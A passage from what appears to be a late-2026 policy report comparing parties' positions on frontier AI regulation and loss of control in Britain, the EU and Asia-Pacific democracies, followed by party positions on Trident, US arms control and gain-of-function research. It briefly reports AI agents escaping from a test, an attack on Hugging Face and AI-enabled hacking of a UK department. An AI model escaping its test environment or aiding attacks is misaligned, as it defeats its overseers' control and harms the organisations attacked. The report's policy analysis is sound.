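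Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but members heard that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its systems meet it. Former employees described contracts and financial pressures that discouraged staff from speaking out. The committee identified ten weaknesses, including missing definitions of unacceptable harm, no compulsory reporting of incidents and near misses, and too few safeguards for models that nobody can recall once others have copied them.

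The members presented safety as compatible with economic growth. They calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more readily if they trusted it. Labour can use this argument to support a law while still emphasising growth.

The timetable may be the bigger problem. The current session began in May 2026, and another law firm, writing on Mondaq, does not expect the next King's Speech before late 2027. A bill introduced then that took as long as the Crime and Policing Act would become law around the beginning of 2029, and Britain must hold its next general election that year at the latest. Ministers need not wait, however, because they can introduce a bill in the middle of a session.

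### Burnham's statement of 30 November

The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a Financial Times assessment that AI seemed "largely peripheral" to Burnham when he took office in July. He gave Narayan a seat at the Cabinet table but later admitted that colleagues had to persuade him. At the Labour conference he promised to put AI "centre stage" during the G20 presidency. In the October Budget the Treasury added £120 million for the AI Security Institute, according to Nation.Cymru's *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*.

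Two events in late November then made the subject a higher priority. Hackers attacked the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and Burnham said that the speed and nature of the attack indicated that the hackers had used AI tools. On 29 November the institute wrote to warn him that, on the current course, AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

Burnham read from the letter the next day at the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of other Commons committees question the prime minister. Lynch and Corbett's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quoted the institute as "highly uncertain" about how far AI would go in building its own successors. Burnham was firmer, saying that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" and that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to 10 Downing Street's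 *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and quickly report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

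Burnham hopes other leaders will agree to these as a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit, which IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates to 27 and 28 November 2027. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The AI Security Institute is to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

| Subject | Early September 2026 | 30 November 2026 |
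|---|---|---|
| Danger Burnham named | "Risks to national security" | AI that improves itself beyond human control |
| International aim | Work with partners on safety standards | G20 agreement on four guardrails |
| Responsibility in government | AI minister in the Cabinet | Also a Cabinet committee under the prime minister |
| Demands on companies | Develop products safely | Be transparent and work with the AI Security Institute |
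| Bill on frontier AI | None | None announced |
| Ban on superintelligence | Government opposed it | No support announced |
| Emergency shutdown power | Government rejected it | None announced |

The most important change is that the prime minister himself now names loss of control as a danger. Together with the proposed agreement to address it, this puts the government's position at step 3 on the scale, two steps above most of the 2024 manifestos. But nobody has agreed to the proposal yet, and the summit is almost a year away.

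The only bill Downing Street named was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would toughen security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This should help hospitals and power companies withstand AI-enabled attacks. Downing Street's description of the bill mentions no restrictions on training AI models that could carry out such attacks.

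The third guardrail shows the difficulty of relying on requests. The AI Security Institute can test a model only if the developer provides it, and in September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, from British testers. Burnham asked companies for transparency and offered them the institute's help. The business and science committee's proposals would have allowed a regulator to demand access. The committee had also warned ministers not to delay domestic safeguards while seeking an international agreement.

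### Where the parties stood in late 2026

Most of the evidence since the 2024 manifestos comes from individual politicians. Each step in the table describes the statement or proposal in that row, which may go further than the party as a whole would.

| Party | Most recent evidence | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Burnham's four guardrails, November 2026 | 3 |
| Conservatives | Harper's defence of existing regulators, June 2026 | 1 |
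| Liberal Democrats | Clement-Jones's shutdown amendment, September 2026 | 2 |
| Greens | Five-point plan, September 2026 | 2 |
| Plaid Cymru | Lake's call for binding rules, November 2026 | 3 |
| SNP | SNP signatures on the letter supporting a ban, September 2026 | Party position unclear |
| Reform UK | No AI pledge in its 2024 manifesto | Current position unclear |

Conservative positions vary more than the party's row in the table suggests. Julia Lopez, the shadow technology secretary, said in May that Labour was driving technology companies away with high costs and "regulatory uncertainty". Her objection applies at least as much to vague promises of regulation as to a clear law. By contrast, Lord Fairfax asked the government in January to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat and prohibit its development in Britain. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists the former Conservative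 ministers Viscount Camrose and John Whittingdale among its supporters.

For the Liberal Democrats, Ed Davey raised the danger with Burnham in the Commons, and Clement-Jones proposed an amendment that would let the state shut down an autonomous system. That power brings the amendment close to step 3, but it addresses catastrophic rather than existential harm. Clement-Jones has co-chaired Parliament's cross-party group on AI for nine years. In a January speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), he said he remained optimistic about AI's potential but was "increasingly alarmed" about its direction, especially in defence.

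The Greens announced a party plan for a worldwide body to oversee and regulate AI development and a legal ban on weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They also want public money for AI that serves the public good, protections that keep important workplace decisions in human hands, and British infrastructure to end reliance on American technology. Their working group was already drafting the proposals when the party brought the announcement forward after the September warnings, partly for tactical reasons. Only the worldwide body directly addresses loss of control, and the Greens did not say what it would forbid. Chi Onwurah, a Labour committee chair, agreed that AI needed regulation but called the plan "a hodge-podge of buzzwords".

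Plaid Cymru has moved furthest from its 2024 manifesto, which contained no pledge on AI. On 19 November its MP Ben Lake led the Commons debate on advanced AI. He planned to ask the government to restrict "runaway machine intelligence", regulate the most powerful systems and use the G20 presidency to seek international rules, according to Davies. Lake said he was proud that Plaid Cymru was "at the forefront" of the subject, which suggests he was also speaking for his party. After Burnham's statement, Lake welcomed the search for an agreement and said there was "no time to lose", according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

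## Party positions in the European Union and other democracies

The European Union (EU) already has a law that places binding duties on companies that build the most powerful AI models, as Labour promised to do in Britain. A large majority of the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, and a smaller majority delayed other parts of the law in June 2026. Since September 2026, members from the centre-right and the centre-left have called for international rules on AI, and several have compared AI with nuclear weapons. As of early December, no political group appears to have made a ban on superintelligence its policy.

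Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) sit in political groups of national parties with similar views. The largest are the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the centre-left Socialists and Democrats (S&D). The European Commission proposes laws, and Parliament and the national governments must both approve them. A group usually contains some parties that govern at home and others in opposition, so its votes cannot be read as those of a government or an opposition.

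### How the AI Act came to cover the most powerful models

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, classified AI systems by their use. Software that chose between job applicants would have had to meet strict requirements, while a spam filter would have faced almost none. This approach did not suit general-purpose models, which can do both jobs and have no single use. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this problem obvious while the law was still being negotiated.

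In April 2023, 12 MEPs working on the EU's AI Act asked Joe Biden and Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, to hold a summit on controlling the development of very powerful AI. They said the technology was advancing faster than expected, according to Reuters' *EU lawmakers call for summit to control 'very powerful' AI* (2023). In June, Parliament adopted a negotiating position that covered all developers of foundation models, which are large models on which other companies build products. It would have required them to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

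In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper that rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct, initially without penalties. Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, were two of the few European companies developing such models. The last round of talks took 37 hours, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024). Negotiators agreed on light duties for most general-purpose models and heavier ones for models with "systemic risk".

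Under the Act, systemic risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and could seriously affect public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train it. Sanders and Casar chose the same threshold for their proposed pause in the United States. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception, and the Commission can also classify models below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

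Developers of these models have four main duties:

1. Test the model, including through deliberate attempts to make it misbehave.
2. Assess and reduce the systemic risks it could create in the EU.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, a part of the Commission.
4. Protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and attack.

The duties took effect in August 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater.

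The Act refers to loss of control only in its preamble, in a phrase it shares with the Bletchley Declaration. A preamble guides courts but creates no duty, so the Act is at step 2 on the four-step scale, close to step 3. The accompanying code of practice is more explicit. Companies that sign it agree to assess loss of control as one of four specified risks. But independent experts drafted the code, so it is poor evidence of what any political party believes.

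### How the groups voted on the Act

The table gives votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. All figures come from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that compiles Parliament's records. Those for the final Act are from its page *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and those for the negotiating position are from its page of the same name on the 2023 vote. The last column, from *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, covers the 2026 Omnibus, a package of changes to the Act.

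| Group | Negotiating position, June 2023 | Final Act, March 2024 | Omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | 14–2–20 | 4–21–4 | 8–31–2 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 65–0–1 | 58–6–0 | 35–2–9 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 126–2–1 | 129–0–1 | 114–4–11 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 85–1–7 | 80–2–7 | 57–0–11 |
| European People's Party | 131–6–11 | 153–1–4 | 167–0–1 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | 37–8–16 | 38–8–13 | 13–0–62 |
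| Identity and Democracy (far right, dissolved in 2024) | 17–3–29 | 41–1–11 | – |
| Patriots for Europe (far right) | – | – | 20–6–51 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations (far right) | – | – | 0–0–22 |
| All members, including non-attached | 499–28–93 | 523–46–49 | 423–57–174 |

Between the two votes on the AI Act, the Left moved from abstention to opposition, while Identity and Democracy moved from abstention to support. Views on surveillance explain these shifts better than views on catastrophic risk do. In 2023 Parliament wanted a full ban on AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing, but the final law only limited how the police could use biometric identification. That change would displease the radical left and please parties that want stronger policing. The Greens' support also fell slightly and the EPP's rose, which fits this explanation.

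A broad majority accepted duties for the most powerful models as part of a much larger deal, so the final vote on the AI Act does not show how many members would have voted for those duties alone. Votes against the Act do not necessarily show opposition to the duties either, since the 21 members of the Left who opposed it may have had no objection to testing advanced AI.

### The 2026 Omnibus

Many of the Act's rules for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, before the technical standards were ready. The Omnibus postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products covered by EU safety law. Machinery now has to meet only its own sector's safety rules. The Omnibus also banned AI tools that produce sexual images of people without their consent and extended some small-business exemptions to slightly larger companies.

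None of the delays that the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa lists in *Изкуствен интелект* concerns models with systemic risk. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), the changes keep the law's main provisions. Companies that sell recruitment software got more time to comply, but developers of frontier models still had to test them.

An EPP member and a Renew member steered the Omnibus through Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026). 24 Chasa reported that the EPP's Arba Kokalari, from Sweden, told entrepreneurs and engineers that Parliament was pressing the "pause" button on the AI Act. Kokalari wanted to halt some of the regulation of AI, whereas safety campaigners use "pause" to mean halting its development.

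Members of the European Parliament adopted their own version of the package to simplify EU rules on AI in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026). In June, after negotiations with the national governments, 174 abstained. Pisonero Hernández reported in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* that the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) abstained because they thought the package did too little to simplify the rules and support AI development. The Patriots, Europe of Sovereign Nations and Renew also wanted more simplification. The Patriots tried to have Parliament reject the deal and lost by 468 votes to 135.

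The Greens and the Left objected for the opposite reason, saying that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act at all. Three-quarters of the Greens who took part still voted for the package, while three-quarters of the Left voted against it. Both groups welcomed the ban on sexual images, which may explain why so many Greens supported a package whose purpose they disliked.

### AI liability after the summer's incidents

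The July attack on Hugging Face revived an older dispute about who pays when an AI system causes damage. The Commission proposed an AI liability directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (October 2026), Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei about the gaps the withdrawal left. Benifei, an Italian S&D member, had helped lead Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act. Jahangir noted that recent incidents had raised the question of who is responsible for harm during testing, before a company sells anything.

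Existing law would not help much in such a case. The EU's revised product liability directive, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026, covers software, but only individuals can claim under it, so Hugging Face, as a company, could not. The directive covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it may not cover an agent that escapes from a test.

Members of the European Parliament argued in Strasbourg on 22 October over a new law on AI developers' liability. Alex Agius Saliba, a vice-president of the S&D group, called the withdrawal of the proposal a big mistake and urged the Commission to bring it back. Centre-left and Green members wanted developers to be liable for AI-enabled hacking, much as manufacturers are liable for faulty goods, while centre-right members asked for less bureaucracy and more private investment. This account comes from 72news.ru's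 *В Европарламенте поссорились из-за правил ответственности для создателей ИИ* (2026), a Russian summary of a Politico report.

In a debate on AI liability rules, one Green member said that nobody calls a phone charger innovative if it explodes in your house (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The comparison works for a product that injures its owner, but less well for harm too great for any company to pay for. Commissioner Jozef Síkela said that the Commission had dropped the directive because governments and MEPs could not agree on it. They might fail to agree again, because the centre is still divided.

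### Limits on superintelligence

Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green, signed an international call for "red lines" on AI in September 2025. Euronews (2025) reported that the signatories warned of engineered pandemics, human rights abuses and the loss of human control over advanced systems, and wanted binding worldwide limits. The call reaches step 3 on the scale, but both signed as individuals, and their groups had not adopted the text.

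A conservative member has come close to the same position. In the October debate, Manolis Kefalogiannis of New Democracy, Greece's governing party and a member of the EPP, described a progression from today's specialised systems to a superintelligence that could surpass humans in every intellectual ability. He recalled that humanity took steps to limit nuclear weapons in 1968, and proposed an international conference to set principles and limits for AI before it overtakes people. He did not say what the limits should be or whether they should include a ban. ekriti.gr's *Κεφαλογιάννης από το Ευρωκοινοβούλιο* prints the speech in full.

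Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member of the EPP, said that "something terrible might happen" if politicians did not regulate the pace of AI development. He was speaking at a meeting where the computer scientist Stuart Russell warned of a loss of control and the head of PauseAI asked for a pause on superintelligence, according to PauseAI's *EU parliamentarians acknowledge the catastrophic risks of artificial intelligence*. As in Britain, a campaign group had brought the subject to politicians. PauseAI also chose which remarks to publish, so its account is weak evidence of what the other members present thought.

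Several speakers in the October debate compared AI's potential risks with those of nuclear weapons (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Renew, argued that Europe must start talking to people it disagrees with, "and that means talking to China". Members of the US Congress more often mention China as a reason to develop AI faster. European politicians may find negotiation easier to support because no European company leads in AI, so Europe would give up less than the United States under a joint limit.

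In November, the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with the EU taking a leading role. The vote was 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution is not binding, and most of it concerned elections, public administration and EU institutions' use of AI. The passage on an agreement referred broadly to technologies with consequences for global security and society, but it suggested that members wanted more than another set of voluntary principles, which puts it at step 2.

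The nuclear model would also be awkward for Europe. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and required every other state that joined not to acquire them. An AI agreement built the same way would leave the most advanced systems with American and Chinese developers. But in the same resolution, members called for European "strategic autonomy" at every stage of AI production. They would have to decide whether a European company could build systems that the agreement barred others from building.

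Late that month Parliament approved another resolution, on the global governance of AI, which raised the prospect of a United Nations body for independent evaluation. The body would study AI's effects on rights, jobs, health and the environment. The resolution's first signatory was Letizia Moratti of Forza Italia, an EPP member and former mayor of Milan, who wants Milan to host the body. In il Giornale's interview *Letizia Moratti*, she said that governments should understand and measure AI before regulating it, and that nobody needed more bureaucracy. Better evaluation could help detect dangerous capabilities, but ambition for Milan was at least part of the motive for the proposal.

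Other members still treated superintelligence mainly as a prize. dariotamburrano.it's *Letter to the Conference of Presidents* (2026), written in June, asks Parliament's leaders for a standing committee on AI and robotics. It compares the development of superintelligence with earlier contests for strategic supremacy and says Europe lags in investment, infrastructure and industrial scale. A standing committee could examine loss of control as well as industrial policy, but one founded for this reason would probably begin with industrial policy.

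### National governments and parties in Europe

Von der Leyen, a member of Germany's Christian Democrats and the EPP, committed herself in September 2026 to limiting AI. Euronews asked in the headline of *Limitare l'IA è un'illusione per l'UE, nonostante l'impegno di von der Leyen?* (2026) whether the EU could actually do this. Her promise is in tension with many EPP members' argument that Europe already regulates too much.

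Germany's Christian Democrats and Social Democrats have governed together since May 2025. Their groups in the European Parliament are now on opposite sides of the liability dispute, although the German members may not all follow their group's majority. The earlier coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and liberals is a more informative case. In November 2023 its government resisted the binding rules on foundation models that all three parties' groups in the European Parliament had voted for that June. Ministers had to consider a domestic industry, while MEPs were defending a text they had written.

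The Omnibus vote followed political groups fairly closely, except among French members. Of the 73 who took part, 57 abstained, 9 voted against and 7 voted for, whereas 73 percent of the Germans supported it. The far-right National Rally won 30 of France's seats in 2024, so at least 27 of the French members who abstained came from other parties, including Grégory Allione of President Emmanuel Macron's party, Renaissance. Since the Omnibus left the systemic-risk duties in place, the French had some other reason to hesitate.

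Italy's governing parties sit in three different groups in the European Parliament. The EPP, which includes Forza Italia, voted almost unanimously for the Omnibus. Most members abstained in both the ECR, which includes Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's party, and the Patriots, which include the League. Thirty-two Italian members abstained, so the coalition probably split, although its parties share responsibility for AI policy in Rome.

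The People's Party (ÖVP), which leads Austria's government, welcomed the delays. In EVP-Pressedienst's *Kircher/Mandl* (2026), a press release from the day of the vote, Sophia Kircher said that rules must protect people where necessary but never slow progress. Her colleague Lukas Mandl called it an alarm signal that the United States had just barred foreigners from using one of Anthropic's most powerful systems. He concluded that Europe needed its own AI so that it would not depend on others, whereas a safety campaigner might have asked why the system was too dangerous to share.

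Kristian Vigenin, a Bulgarian member of the S&D, warned in May 2026 that frontier systems could become tools for cyberattacks, disinformation and attacks on critical infrastructure. He wanted to turn the AI Office into a full agency with the staff and expertise to monitor and control the development of advanced AI, according to 24 Chasa's *Вигенин*. In an October speech reported in Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*, he talked mostly about privacy and data protection instead. When the Polish conservative Arkadiusz Mularczyk asked whether strict rules were driving investment away, Vigenin said they were not. His proposal for an agency would do more about loss of control than most of what MEPs said in October, because the AI Office can only enforce the duties on systemic risk if it can check what developers tell it.

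### Canada and the Asia-Pacific democracies

South Korea's parliament went further than the governments of Canada, Australia, Japan, India or New Zealand before the warnings of September 2026.

| Country | In government at the time | Law or policy | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | People Power Party (conservative) | AI Basic Act, December 2024 | 2 |
| Japan | Liberal Democrats and Komeito | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 | 1 |
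| Canada | Liberals | Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, lapsed January 2025 | 1 |
| Australia | Labor | National AI Plan, December 2025 | 1 |
| India | Bharatiya Janata Party and allies | AI Governance Guidelines, November 2025 | 1 |
| New Zealand | National, ACT and New Zealand First | AI strategy, July 2025 | 1 |

The South Korean act requires developers of systems trained above a set amount of computing power to identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life and to monitor safety incidents. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted for it. The conservatives held the presidency and the opposition Democratic Party a majority in parliament, so either side could have seriously obstructed the act. The act also promotes the AI industry, which gave members who cared little about extreme risk a reason to support it.

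Japan's governing coalition lost its lower house majority in October 2024, so it needed opposition votes to pass its AI law. The law lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but contains no penalties. As in South Korea, parties on both sides agreed that the country should use more AI, but they set much weaker rules for the companies that build it than South Korea did.

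Canada's Liberals moved away from AI regulation while in office. Justin Trudeau's government introduced a bill on high-impact AI systems in 2022, but it lapsed when he suspended Parliament in January 2025. That June, Evan Solomon, the AI minister under the new prime minister, Mark Carney, said Canada would put less emphasis on warnings and regulation. Australia's Labor government made a similar shift. In September 2024 it proposed ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses and advanced general-purpose models, but its December 2025 plan relied mainly on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute. Ed Husic, the minister responsible for the guardrails, had called for a dedicated AI law after losing his post.

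India's guidelines put innovation ahead of restraint and recommend no new AI law for now. New Zealand's government chose a light-touch approach that also relied on existing law. The National Party, which leads that government, had shown no more interest in a law on catastrophic risk while in opposition in 2023.

### Ideology, office or industry

Ideology explains attitudes to regulation fairly well. In the European Parliament, the left and the Greens want developers to be liable for harm and the centre-right does not, much as Chueri and Törnberg's study of party families' speeches about AI and work would suggest. New Zealand's National Party took a position similar to the European centre-right's, both in opposition and in government. But ideology does not predict well which politicians talk about loss of control. Those who do include Kefalogiannis and Kolář, Josh Hawley in the United States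 and Lord Fairfax in Britain, all from the centre-right, while most of the Left voted against the AI Act.

Parties often seem to become more cautious about new rules when they are in government. While governing in Berlin, the German Social Democrats and Greens resisted rules that their European groups wanted. Labour in Britain, Labor in Australia and the Liberals in Canada all backed away from binding rules while in power. Husic and Darren Jones both asked for more after leaving the cabinet. The reason may simply be that ministers have to find the money, answer to industry and take the blame for bad laws. Exceptions include Andy Burnham, who as prime minister warned of loss of control; Kefalogiannis, who comes from a governing party; and John Thune, who was leading the Senate majority when he worked on a bill against catastrophic risks.

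The effect of hosting an AI industry on party positions is hardest to judge. France and Germany had companies to protect when they signed their 2023 paper, but Italy signed it without a comparable company. President Trump, who leads the country with the most powerful developers, prefers voluntary arrangements, but California, home to several of the leading developers, passed a binding law. South Korea also has large AI companies, and it legislated almost unanimously. The Austrian conservatives argued that strict rules would leave their country behind because it lacks a frontier company, and parties in countries that have one can also argue that strict rules would leave them behind.

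These explanations also overlap. Conservative parties governed several of the countries with light rules, so the effect of ideology is difficult to separate from the effect of being in government, and national laws cover too many subjects to isolate either one. Comparing what the same party did before and after it entered government, as in Germany and New Zealand, is more useful than comparing different parties across countries. The German case suggests that being in government affects a party's position, while the New Zealand case suggests that it does not, but ministers in neither country had to respond to AI agents that had escaped from a test.

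## Party positions on nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens

Nuclear weapons have divided parties for decades, and research on dangerous pathogens has divided the American parties since Covid-19. Both could cause a catastrophe, but parties seldom argue about whether humanity would survive one. British parties debate Trident mainly in terms of deterrence and cost. In the United States, much of the argument over pathogen research is about who was to blame for the pandemic. Politicians from both American parties want sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders, but Congress has not passed a law requiring all sellers to do so.

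### British parties on Trident

Britain keeps its nuclear weapons on submarines armed with Trident missiles, and at least one submarine is always on patrol. The submarines wear out, so every few decades Parliament has to decide whether to pay for new ones.

Labour has changed its position on nuclear weapons more than any other large party. It fought the 1983 and 1987 elections on a promise to give them up whatever other countries did, lost both, and dropped the promise in 1989. In 2006 Tony Blair's government proposed a new class of submarines to carry the existing missiles, according to the UK Parliament. Dozens of Labour MPs rebelled when the Commons voted in March 2007. David Cameron led the Conservatives in voting for the plan, according to the think tank BASIC's *Britain's political parties and their nuclear postures* (2013). Ritchie (2013) reported in *Trident in UK politics and public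 opinion* that by 2013 Labour was again debating whether to settle for a smaller nuclear force.

Jeremy Corbyn, a long-standing opponent of nuclear weapons, became Labour leader in 2015. Labour's manifesto still supported Trident, but Corbyn had said he would never authorise its use, according to the House of Commons Library's *Strategic Defence Review and spending plans for the Royal Navy*. A deterrent works only if an enemy thinks the prime minister might use it, so Corbyn's statement mattered more than the manifesto on this issue. In July 2016 MPs approved new submarines to carry Trident by 472 votes to 117. Most Labour MPs voted in favour, but Corbyn voted against.

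Keir Starmer ended Labour's ambiguity about nuclear deterrence. After the 2024 election, the party called its commitment to deterrence "unshakeable" and "absolute" (Brixey-Williams, 2024, *How Will the Labour Party Shape UK Nuclear Weapons Policy?*). Andy Burnham has maintained this position. Headlines from late July 2026 in NewsNow's *Nuclear Weapons (UK) news* report that he announced billions of pounds for the deterrent, including £8.4 billion for the new Dreadnought submarines.

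| Party | Earlier position | Most recent position |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Give up nuclear weapons (1983, 1987) | Renew Trident, with new money (July 2026) |
| Conservatives | Replace Trident like for like (2007) | Keep Trident (2024) |
| Liberal Democrats | No like-for-like replacement (2010) | Keep Trident (2024) |
| SNP | Do not renew Trident (2015) | Scrap Trident (2024) |
| Greens | Do not renew Trident (2015) | No nuclear weapons (2024) |

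The Liberal Democrats have moved towards the two larger parties. In coalition with the Conservatives from 2010, they looked for a cheaper system that would not need a submarine permanently at sea. By 2019 their manifesto, excerpted in Salisbury CND's *Trident and the Manifestos*, promised a minimum deterrent and the Dreadnought programme. The SNP, Plaid Cymru and the Greens have been more consistent. In January 2015 they moved in the Commons "That this House believes that Trident should not be renewed", and Corbyn supported the motion (Hansard, 2015). The submarines are based in Scotland, so for the SNP the dispute is also about whether London should decide what Scotland hosts.

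### What the argument over Trident is about

In 2019 the Conservatives wrote that Trident "guarantees our security", and Labour combined renewal with multilateral efforts towards a world without nuclear weapons. Salisbury CND reprints a case for cancelling Trident that includes a warning about "cold war nightmares" but then turns to how the savings could pay for low-carbon technology and help other countries with the climate emergency. The New Statesman summarised the objections of the time as wasteful expense and irrelevance after the Cold War. Greenpeace estimated that replacing Trident would cost £34 billion, while the government estimated £20 billion.

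British parties can argue about the cost of Trident without being indifferent to nuclear war. Trident's supporters believe that it makes an attack on Britain less likely, and the Commons Library reports their view that its cost is small compared with the strategic risks of giving it up. Britain also has only a few hundred warheads, while the United States and Russia each have several thousand, so scrapping Britain's would leave most of the danger of an all-out war in place. Because a British party's decision has little effect on the risk of extinction, it is reasonable for the party to argue about cost.

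The discussion sometimes covers human consequences, but it is more often about equipment. During the 2016 debate, an SNP member asked Theresa May, then prime minister, whether she would authorise a strike that could kill 100,000 innocent people, and she said yes. *The hidden expansion of Britain’s nuclear strategy*, an article in the left-wing newspaper Morning Star, complains that someone at a Commons defence committee meeting joked about firing missiles from under the Arctic ice, at a time when Britain was adding aircraft to its nuclear forces.

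Trident has not always been an important election issue, even when parties' positions on it were clear. In 2010 it was the most prominent difference between the main parties on defence, but defence had not become a major issue in the campaign, according to Jane's Defence Weekly's *Trident the major difference for UK parties*. In 2015 the SNP drew more attention to Trident by making it a "red line" in any negotiations to put Labour into government. A smaller party can raise an issue's prominence this way when a larger party may need its votes.

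### American parties on arms control and testing

Both American parties once supported arms control. Richard Nixon, Ronald Reagan and George H. W. Bush, all Republicans, signed treaties with Moscow. The parties split more clearly in 1999, when the Senate rejected a worldwide ban on nuclear tests and only four Republicans voted for it. Barack Obama's New START treaty, which capped American and Russian long-range weapons, passed in 2010 with the votes of 13 Republicans and every Democrat present. It expired in February 2026. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to build a missile defence shield over the whole country, which might limit the damage from an attack but would not limit the number of weapons.

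Trump has not been consistent about nuclear weapons. In January 2025 he said he wanted to talk to Russia and China about reducing them, but that October he told the Department of War to start testing them "on an equal basis" with other countries. In *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control podcast hosts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Department of War, is responsible for nuclear tests. They said it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions or missile flights, even after later statements by the vice-president and the defence secretary. Dina Titus, a Democrat who represents Las Vegas, promised a bill to stop any explosive tests, which would probably take place in Nevada.

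Experts' main objection to renewed US nuclear testing was that other countries would follow and use the chance to catch up, a consensus reported in *Experts* (Losey, 2025). The United States carried out more than 1,000 explosive tests before it stopped in 1992, more than any other country, so it has the least to learn from new ones. A Republican who cares only about staying ahead of China could oppose testing on these grounds.

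In late 2026 Democrats focused on opposing a deal to help Saudi Arabia build nuclear power stations, which the Trump administration signed in July. The dispute is over enrichment, because the equipment that makes reactor fuel can also make material for a bomb. The Saudis did not promise to forgo enrichment or accept stricter international inspections, both standard in earlier deals, according to JNS's *House Dems introduce resolution to disapprove Saudi nuclear deal*. Trump has denied that the Saudis would enrich uranium. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts called the deal "the starting gun for a Middle East nuclear arms race" in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Aim to Block Trump Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia* (2026).

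Markey and Jeff Merkley of Oregon planned to force a Senate vote in early December, shortly before the deal was due to take effect. They expected to lose but wanted their colleagues' positions on record, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *Two Senate Democrats push last-ditch effort to block Saudi nuclear deal* (2026). The parties are not completely divided on the issue. Two Republican senators, John Kennedy and Rand Paul, joined 16 Democrats in asking the government to release secret letters attached to the deal. The Biden administration had also been willing to discuss a Saudi nuclear programme in return for Saudi recognition of Israel.

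A regional arms race could end in a catastrophe, but one far short of human extinction. The proposals that come closest to addressing existential risk are two resolutions, one in each house of Congress, that urge American leaders to work to eliminate nuclear weapons. The campaign group Back from the Brink promotes them in *Our Congressional Resolutions* (2025). Neither would have the force of law if passed.

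### How gain-of-function research became partisan

Gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more transmissible or dangerous, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for or how to prepare a vaccine. An accident could release the altered pathogen, and a published method could help someone make a weapon. The work became controversial in 2011, when researchers altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets.

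At first the dispute did not follow party lines. Obama's administration paused federal funding for some of this research in 2014, and Trump's first administration lifted the pause in 2017. Covid-19 changed the politics because the pandemic began in Wuhan, the Chinese city where a laboratory studied bat coronaviruses, partly with American public money. Many Republicans came to believe the virus had escaped from the laboratory. They blamed Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded some of the work and who had become the public face of the government's pandemic response.

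The origin of the virus that causes COVID-19 is still unknown. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely than a natural one, but with low confidence, and other American intelligence agencies have leaned toward a natural origin. Commentators have often been much more certain. Fierce Biotech dismissed a laboratory origin in the headline *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory*, while Salgado (2026) called it "almost certain" in *NIH Announces Policy to Prohibit Gain-of-Function Research*. Salgado, writing for a conservative website, connected the new restrictions on this research with Fauci, his pardon by Biden, and officials who "shut down our country". Readers who resented the lockdowns could support the restrictions without thinking about future pandemics.

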